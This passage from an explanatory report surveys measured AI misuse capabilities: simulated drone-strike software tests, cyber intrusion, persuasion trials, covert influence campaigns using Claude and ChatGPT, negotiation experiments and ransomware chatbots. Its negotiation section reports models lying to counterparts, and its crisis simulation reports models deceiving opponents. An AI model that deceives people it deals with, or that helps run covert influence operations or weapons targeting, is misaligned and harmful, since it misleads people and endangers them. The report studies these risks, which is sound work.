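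Models were also fairly good at locating people from what they wrote. Given a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, the best model had a median error of 20.1 km from the user's home. Kimi K3's median error was 26.4 km, and always guessing New York would have given 727 km. For 135 of the users, at least one of six models reliably guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had mentioned an identifiable place, such as a street or a university hall. Anthropic attributed 23 of the 135 results mostly to luck. Because the posts dated from 2010, the company checked whether models had memorised them and found no sign of it.

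### Drone software in simulation

In its weapons tests, Anthropic had a model write flight software for a simulated small drone with a camera. Each task came with a written brief and required the drone to hit a vehicle on a road, drop a weight close to a target, or reach a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. After a flight, the model received the sort of data an engineer would collect from a test flight and revised the code before flying again. Most tasks allowed 12 flights.

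The table gives the main results for the first two tasks.

| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, highly visible car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 m of a still target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
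| Drop within 5 m of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Drop within 5 m of a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

Every model almost always failed the hardest versions of the strike task, in which the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. In the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination when the satellite signal was clean. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres on about a third of its flights. When the simulator fed the drone false positions, no model succeeded in the hardest version.

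Small differences in the strike results mean little. Each percentage for a single setting comes from five separate trials of 12 launches, and a model that finds a good solution early in a trial can use it for the remaining launches. Kimi K3's 1.6% against a moving car is about one hit in 60. The gap between 80% and 5% is much too large to be due to chance.

The models' ranking also changed with the task. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at locating photographs but worse at guiding a drone to a vehicle. Kimi K3 was close to the leaders at linking accounts but far behind them at hitting a car. A model's general strength is therefore only a rough guide to its ability in a particular military field, and a developer that tested a model in only one field could miss a danger in another.

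Anthropic acknowledges that all the tests took place in simulation, and that nothing replaces hardware testing for a weapon that has to work on a battlefield. The simulated scenery was much simpler than real scenery, which made vehicles easier to recognise in some ways but also easier to camouflage. The tests did not measure uplift. Cases collected by Boulanin and colleagues show that armed forces already use the tracking features of commercial drones, so the relevant comparison is with a product that someone can buy, and Anthropic did not make that comparison.

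Anthropic sees the scores as a minimum, because the models worked without the internet, existing software or a human partner. It says its investigators have caught people successfully using models for this kind of work. It also warns against relying on the lag of open-weight models for protection, since they are close behind. This warning seems right for finding people and for dropping a weight on a slow target, where Kimi K3 already did reasonably well, but it is less convincing for hitting a moving vehicle. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, as it sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones, and the same publication argues for protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips.

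### From writing code to breaking in or building a weapon

A model that can write code is much closer to being able to hack a company than to being able to build a weapon, though it can't necessarily do either. A computer network is largely made of software, so an intruder can carry out most of an attack with code, and a simulated network can closely resemble a real one.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The systems were weakly protected, so the incidents are little evidence of how the models would perform against a careful organisation.

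Human defenders are the main thing missing from the published results. A security team can notice an intruder, disconnect a machine or change passwords during an attack. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access under those conditions. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

RAND expects novices to benefit from coding agents, which can now write and run attack programs on request. Chatbots can help a beginner install the agent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new and the tools gave them nothing that a typical threat actor lacked. The two accounts could both be correct, since a typical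 attacker is not a novice.

To profit from an intrusion, a criminal must also choose a victim with something worth stealing, turn the access into money and avoid arrest, none of which coding tests cover. In April, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported security executive Kevin Mandia's view that fear of US government retaliation would probably keep hackers away from critical infrastructure. That fear would deter a state or an established gang more than someone who expects never to be identified.

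Software is only one component of a weapon. Somebody still has to obtain, assemble and test the airframe, motors, sensors and explosive. Some of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. Handling explosives safely and recognising from a vibration that a motor is badly mounted are examples. A military force also needs suppliers, trained crews, repairs and someone to decide where to send the drones. Anthropic accepts that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

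How much a model helps therefore depends on which of these things a group already has. A militia that has many drones but no software engineers could gain a good deal. Someone who has a laptop but no drone would only be able to run a simulation. Reliability matters less to a group with plenty of cheap drones, because it can accept many misses.

The gap in physical skills may also be narrowing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the seemingly simple tasks that models still did poorly. By September, the best models could steer a simulated drone into a parked car most of the time. Burke's flight had already shown that software written by a model can control a real aircraft, although an ordinary flight is much easier than attacking a moving or hidden target.

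### What defenders gain

Software maintainers can use the same skill to find flaws before an attacker does. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said AI was making it possible to find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month.

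A fix protects only those who install it. Axios points out that finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than patching it, and a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. After the April test, the AI Security Institute therefore recommended ordinary precautions: regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging.

Attackers can also give an agent more freedom. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely, and he expected AI-assisted attacks to grow as a result. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's computer, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own agent disconnects the wrong machine. Its managers will therefore want a person to approve each change, which takes time. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands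 a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reconsider their risks.

The benefit to defenders is much less clear outside computer security. Anthropic says researchers still need to find out whether capable models can help protect privacy and physical safety as they help protect networks. Someone could ask a model what a photograph reveals before posting it, but that does nothing about photographs they have already posted.

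## Persuasion in trials and in real campaigns

Persuasion is harder to measure than coding ability because the result depends on another person, who may agree out of politeness, change their mind back a week later or never read the message. In large trials since 2025, models have changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did. Yet most of the covert campaigns that AI companies have caught using such models attracted few readers.

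### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what people think or do by communicating with them. Manipulation means influencing someone by hidden or unfair means, often against their interests. Deception means leading someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false.

Suppose a charity has a model write to a recently widowed man, asking him to give money to flood victims. A letter that truthfully explains what the money will buy is ordinary persuasion. Claiming that another donor will double his gift, when no such donor exists, is deception. Telling him nothing false but sending the letter on his wedding anniversary, because lonely people give more, is manipulation. The categories overlap, since lying is a common way to manipulate people, and all three occur in bargaining.

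Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, define persuasion and manipulation together as causing significant shifts in opinion through dialogue, especially by unfair means. This makes testing simpler, because a shift in opinion is easier to measure than fairness. But an honest letter and a manipulative one would get the same score if they changed a reader's opinion equally. Regulators need to distinguish the two, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names "harmful manipulation", not persuasion in general, as a risk.

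An influence operation is deceptive even if everything it publishes is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them or what they intend. In the campaign it describes, accounts in Russia promoted an institute in Israel that called itself an "expert community". Readers who knew the promotion came from Russia might have trusted the institute less.

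### How researchers measure a change of mind

In a typical trial, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group either has no conversation or chats about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary drift in people's answers for persuasion.

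An effect of 10 points is an average change in opinion, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. The effect may also fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*).

Some studies instead ask people which argument seems more persuasive. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) compared arguments from a Reddit debating forum with arguments by three older models. In 83% of cases, paid reviewers thought the model's argument was more likely to change the original poster's mind. But the reviewers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the human arguments had actually changed that person's mind.

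Even when a trial measures a change of opinion, that change may never lead to a vote or a payment. Moving a slider on a survey has no consequences for the respondent. A voter has to keep the new opinion until election day, care about it more than other issues, and turn out. Someone making a payment has to part with money and may have second thoughts first.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. They recruited 14,779 UK adults, and a model tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 points in another. In the first trial,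 it also led participants to give more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second trial, instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 experimental conditions in one trial and eight in the other, they could have missed a modest one.

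They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign may therefore find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to win over opponents and get them to act. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not carry over to harder decisions.

### What the largest trials found

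The 2025 trials were the largest. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word model-written message.

The researchers tried eight instructions, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

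In the 2025 trials, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. An operator who knows nothing about the target is therefore at little disadvantage, at least in political argument. Many people had feared that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Dönmez and Falenska cite a controlled study by Salvi and colleagues that raised this concern, and another in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were more persuasive than generic ones.

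The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This would hinder an honest campaign, which would have to check the claims or accept some embarrassment, more than a dishonest one. Persuasive models can also correct false beliefs. In a study that Dönmez and Falenska describe, evidence-based conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%.

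Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model's. Model size mattered less consistently. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, but they found no clear trend among commercial models. A group without access to a leading model may therefore still be able to run a persuasive one.

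None of this shows how models compare with people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the model and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

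| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. They competed by text, which may suit a model better than canvassers used to speaking with donors.

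Speed explains much of the lead. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A covert operator who wants a model to pass for a person would probably have to slow it down, and would lose that advantage. The operator would still have the equivalent of a well-coached debater, and could run many conversations at once.

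### Why the Shanghai scores are so much higher

Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had ten models try to persuade another language model instead of a person. The models changed its opinion in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts. In a separate test, they got simulated voters to change their decision 65.3% to 94.4% of the time.

The opinion test counts any shift above zero as a success, while the human trials measure the size of the shift. These percentages are therefore not comparable to the trials' much lower figures of around 10 points. A model that moved every listener by one point on a hundred-point scale would score 100% in the Shanghai test and have an effect of one point in the human trials.

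The listeners also differ, because they are language models trained to be helpful and agreeable. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to a bias towards compliance. When they trained listener models to resist persuasion, the shifts shrank by up to 62%. The scores are useful for comparing models and for judging whether one AI agent could persuade another, but they don't measure the share of people a model would convince.

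Even the human trials leave much uncertain. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help AI systems escape human control, including persuasion. They rated the evidence on persuasion only "weakly plausible" because there were few studies and their settings were narrow. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of harm. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The reviewers also suspected that their sample included too many striking positive results, because studies that find nothing get less attention.

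Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and some of these objections don't apply to newer studies. The petition and donation experiments measured real actions, and the later trials used more recent models. But the participants were paid to take part, and overlapping teams ran all the largest trials, mostly on British political questions. Nobody has shown that the results hold when a stranger sends an unwanted message to someone who can ignore it.

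### How far real campaigns spread

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used its Claude models. On 8 October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers a Russian campaign it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines".

Anthropic rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far material spreads. At level 1, material stays within one community on one platform. The operations at level 2 used several channels but showed no sign of spreading beyond their own network. Material from those at level 3 circulated on several platforms. The one case Anthropic identified at level 4 had reached daily radio broadcasts and local news outlets. The highest levels require signs of broad public attention or an effect on policy. OpenAI also rates campaigns from 1 to 6.

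| Operation | Main channels | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Marketer in Kenya posing as ordinary citizens | Posts on one platform | 1 |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and matching accounts | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement | The movement's own media and social media accounts | 2 |
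| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging platforms and foreign social media | 3 |
| One supporter of an opposition party in Bangladesh | Videos on several platforms | 3 |
| Operator working for United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Articles in about a dozen real publications | 4 |
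| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | False think tank with real local staff | 5 |
| People producing content for Russian state media | Established state outlets | No rating |

A higher level on the scale doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Bangladeshi operation was rated 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The scale also doesn't measure belief, so a false story that a million people see and recognise as false could be rated higher than one that changes a hundred people's votes.

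Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few people outside the network reacted to them. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise describes operations that rely on large amounts of poor-quality material and get very little engagement. Anthropic's figures are low partly because it stopped some operations before they could build an audience.

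According to Anthropic, the material with the widest real audience went out through state media. The operator in the Central African Republic had a radio station. According to an investigation by the group All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner set it up in 2017. The station let him reach listeners without first having to attract them, whereas fake grassroots accounts start with no followers and have to look genuine.

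### Using other people's credibility

"Dark Clark" took its name from Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led the Social Research Center, a think tank in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who appear to have done research in good faith, unaware that Russians were in charge. Much of what it published was their own work rather than AI-generated text.

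The operators used ChatGPT to write false leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) cites such denials and fact-checks as signs that the campaign had reached a mainstream audience. Officials don't usually deny a rumour that nobody has heard, but a denial doesn't show how many people believed it.

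The operators of "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. Almost 100 articles appeared, some of them reprints. Most of the publications were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media, according to CyberScoop.

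Both campaigns got further than most because outsiders gave them credibility, such as an editor who accepted an article or a local researcher who put real work under the centre's name. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo had already said in 2024, according to LAist, that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main problem of distribution.

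### What the operators gained

Models can be expected to persuade people somewhat less in ordinary life than in trials, because a paid participant reads every reply, while someone scrolling through a social media feed can move on after three words. But the failure of a campaign that nobody reads does not show that models cannot persuade people outside trials, because it gives no information about what would have happened if people had read it.

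Most of these campaigns also didn't use the method that worked best in the trials, which was conversation in which the model could answer each objection. They published posts, articles and videos instead. The campaigns are therefore better evidence that attention is hard to get than that AI-written arguments are weak. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the petition experiments, that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to changing behaviour.

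There is better evidence that operators valued models for producing a lot of text, working in several languages and doing office work. In Bangladesh, one person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The Iranian institutions worked in six languages and planned to cover 20. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He also had it score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic says some of this planning and administration would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

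OpenAI has seen the same pattern. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to help manage social media activity, tidy up data and polish work reports. The Russian accounts in the October cases mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR. The Iranian accounts also drafted internal reports with it, but according to Antoniuk they used it to improve articles, prepare pitches to editors and produce batches of comments as well. OpenAI said the two operations closely resembled complex ones from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier.

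Providers see drafts and plans but little of how audiences react, so their reports may exaggerate this pattern. The operators' own claims of success aren't reliable either. The Turkish company's software recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official's account, but it was also designed to generate artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify the figures. An agency can profit from such figures if its client believes them, even if no voter changes their mind.

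Cheaper production could still matter even if no single article is very persuasive, because an operator can run more campaigns, try more countries and abandon those that fail. One successful fake recording may justify the cost of hundreds of articles that nobody reads. It is hard to say how much of that success is due to AI, since the most successful campaign described here also had a staff of real researchers.

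One of Anthropic's cases comes much closer to the conditions of the trials. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. These contacts already trusted the man and were willing to reply, so the operators didn't have to find an audience. Fraudsters have the same advantage once someone replies to their fake dating profiles. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

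## How well models negotiate, and for whom

In a negotiation, two or more sides with partly opposed interests try to agree on terms. Persuasion often helps, but a negotiator can also win agreement by offering something in return, without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a buyer who still thinks a car is overpriced may buy it if the seller adds a set of winter tyres.

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, models bargained as well as trained people in some settings and surprisingly badly in others. Some extortion gangs already use models in ransom talks.

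### A sale and a ransom demand

Suppose a print shop wants to sell a used press. A dealer has offered 80, so the owner won't take less. The buyer could get a similar press elsewhere for 100, so he won't pay more. Each side's fallback option is what it would do if the talks failed. Negotiation textbooks call this a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between 80 and 100 leaves both sides better off than their fallbacks, so this range is called the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer could get a similar press elsewhere for 75, there would be no such zone and both should walk away.

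Any deal in the zone produces a joint gain of 20, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At a price of 95, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5, so the seller gets 75% of the gain. Researchers often score bargainers by this share. When the sides negotiate over several issues, they can also increase the joint gain. If early delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2, adding it to the deal raises the joint gain from 20 to 28.

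Extortion differs because the threat creates the bargaining situation. Suppose a gang has copied a company's files, and the company expects to lose 100 if the gang publishes them. Before the theft, the company had no reason to pay the gang. Now any payment below 100 looks better than publication, provided the gang keeps its promise not to publish, which no court will enforce. The gang has made the company's fallback worse without offering anything of value.

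An extortionist can also raise the maximum a victim will pay by making the harm look greater. The owner of the press can't raise the buyer's limit as easily, because the buyer can get one elsewhere for 100. The bargaining experiments described below involve trades and job offers with no threat of harm, so they are better evidence about lawful uses than about ransom talks.

### Bargaining with people

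In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students taking a negotiation course at an American business school bargain by text with OpenAI's GPT-5. In a property sale where price was the only issue, the model got 60.3% of the joint gain on average over 68 sessions. It always played the buyer, so the result may not hold when it is the seller. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms, the students, who had just been coached in that kind of negotiation, got 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

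The researchers also measured how much joint gain two bargainers of the same kind achieved in another job negotiation. Pairs of students averaged 87% of the maximum, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. Software that tracked the talks and planned each round helped the weaker models most, and with it no model did significantly worse than the students.

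Zhu and colleagues used another model to judge the transcripts and estimated lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in talks with several issues to 50% in talks about price alone, perhaps because the other side can rarely check a claim about costs or a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share.

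Equal results can also come from very different ways of bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two models from 2024 and "Bayesian agents" in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. The Bayesian agents were programs written only for this game, and they updated their estimate of what the others wanted after every offer. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% across the game's three versions.

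People mostly proposed even trades. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against a tough human. Qian and colleagues warn, though, that such a generous bargainer could give away too much. They also tried two newer, smaller models, which could not reliably propose valid trades.

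### Bargaining with other software

A program built only for bargaining can still beat a general-purpose model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers agree on prices. They compared nine open-weight models with the two strongest specialised programs, and the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. One 70-billion-parameter model made the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was not statistically significant. Another rarely completed a deal because it took longer than the 90 seconds allowed for an answer. The researchers ran the models on a single workstation, so the results suggest what a small group could expect from a model on its own equipment but provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

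*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much customers wanted. The paper compared the results with the outcome that game theory predicts if both sides reason perfectly about each other's incentives and private information.

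The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, if delay carries no penalty, achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. When delay was penalized, it used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

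Buyers and sellers divided the gain from a deal very differently depending on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model was good at reaching efficient deals, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gain against other companies' models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) similarly reports that leading models reached deals 86% to 98% of the time, while their shares of the gain differed by up to 50 percentage points.

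Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually negotiates better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers using Opus 4.5 earned an average of $2.68 more for the same item than those using the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Opus users completed about two more deals each.

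The instructions a model is given also affect how it negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition between agents whose instructions were written by people. Liang and Xu put the number of negotiations at 182,812. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached. A model's default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will bargain for a user who instructs it carefully.

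### Rigid habits and unused knowledge

People adjust how they bargain to the strength of their position, and several studies found that models do this badly. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled on $230,000, halfway between. Two of the four small OpenAI models typically settled on $225,000 when bargaining with copies of themselves, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The models mostly failed to adjust when one side had a better fallback or was under time pressure. One of them, o4-mini, invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

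Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help a model either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. When they told the seller which terms mattered most to the buyer, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it tended to concede on them without getting enough in return. Telling the agents to plan what to ask for in exchange for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

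Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found that the seller's opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1 would be perfect). Opening offers also clustered around a few round numbers, even when the item's value to the seller varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro still tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller, so a rigid habit may do little harm if the opponent shares it, though a person who noticed the habit might be able to exploit it.

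Researchers found these weaknesses in models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in the bargaining studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, and they bargained only with other models. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview, which were much better than earlier models at breaking into networks. These two may also be better negotiators, but equally capable models differ widely in how well they negotiate, so this is less certain than it would be for coding.

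A model can also work for both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they reached a deal, then proposed a better one that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price. A buyer in a hurry has good reason to hide that while negotiating the price, but can safely mention it afterwards. This role suits a model that is good at finding out what people want, even if it bargains poorly.

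### Diplomacy and simulated crises

Bargaining between states often involves threats, so it is more like extortion than bargaining over a sale is. The best-known early negotiating system was Meta's Cicero, built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. One part of Cicero planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Meta reported in *Science* that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. However, it could not negotiate outside the game.

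In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other about their intentions and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

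GPT-4o, by contrast, gave away coloured chips. The models were different, but the results suggest that the same kind of system can be too soft in a trade and too stubborn in a confrontation. In an extortion case, a model that answers threats with threats could be dangerous for a victim who uses it, because the gang may publish the files if talks break down.

The rules of a simulation can encourage aggression. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the language of the conversation affects nine models' choices. Each model advises a fictional country that is the only one with nuclear weapons, and a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game. A model that recommends launching may just be taking the shortest route to winning, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government.

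### Chatbots in ransom talks

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. Its developers often rent it to other criminals, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. In June 2025 a new service of this kind, Global Group, appeared on a cybercrime forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports that the security firm Picus Security investigated the service and found that an AI chatbot greeted victims on the negotiation page. Transcripts showed demands of around $1 million and escalating threats to publish stolen data.

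Affiliates could still follow the chatbot's talks, set deadlines and write to victims themselves. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* notes that people could review what the chatbot was telling victims. Picus judged that Global Group was a new name for two older operations, with few new features apart from the chatbot. It thought the chatbot would save affiliates work and keep talks going across time zones and languages when nobody was available. A demand for $1 million doesn't show that anyone paid it. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* describes the group as now defunct.

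People who negotiate for victims disagreed about how common such chatbots were. In IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (August 2025), James Turgal of the security company Optiv said a few groups were using them. Grayson North of GuidePoint Security had not yet encountered one, though he had seen messages that read as if a model had written them. North's team sometimes appeals to a criminal's sympathy, for instance by saying that the victim is a small family firm. The reporter, Billy Hurley, doubted that this would work on a chatbot. The chip-trading experiment suggests it might, since GPT-4o made generous offers there without anyone pleading with it.

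Paul Caiazzo of Quorum Cyber, another responder, has since told an insurance conference that his team often found itself "initially interacting with an AI chatbot", which he called a development of the past year. According to his account, reported in Urosevic's *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments*, the chatbot poses as a person and collects information from the victim. A human criminal takes over if the sum passes a certain level or the talks go on too long.

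Each of these people sees only his own firm's cases, so their accounts don't show what share of gangs use chatbots. But Caiazzo's description makes sense given the experiments, because a gang that hands routine conversations to a chatbot and keeps the valuable ones for a person limits what it can lose through the chatbot's mistakes.

### FulcrumSec and the use of stolen data

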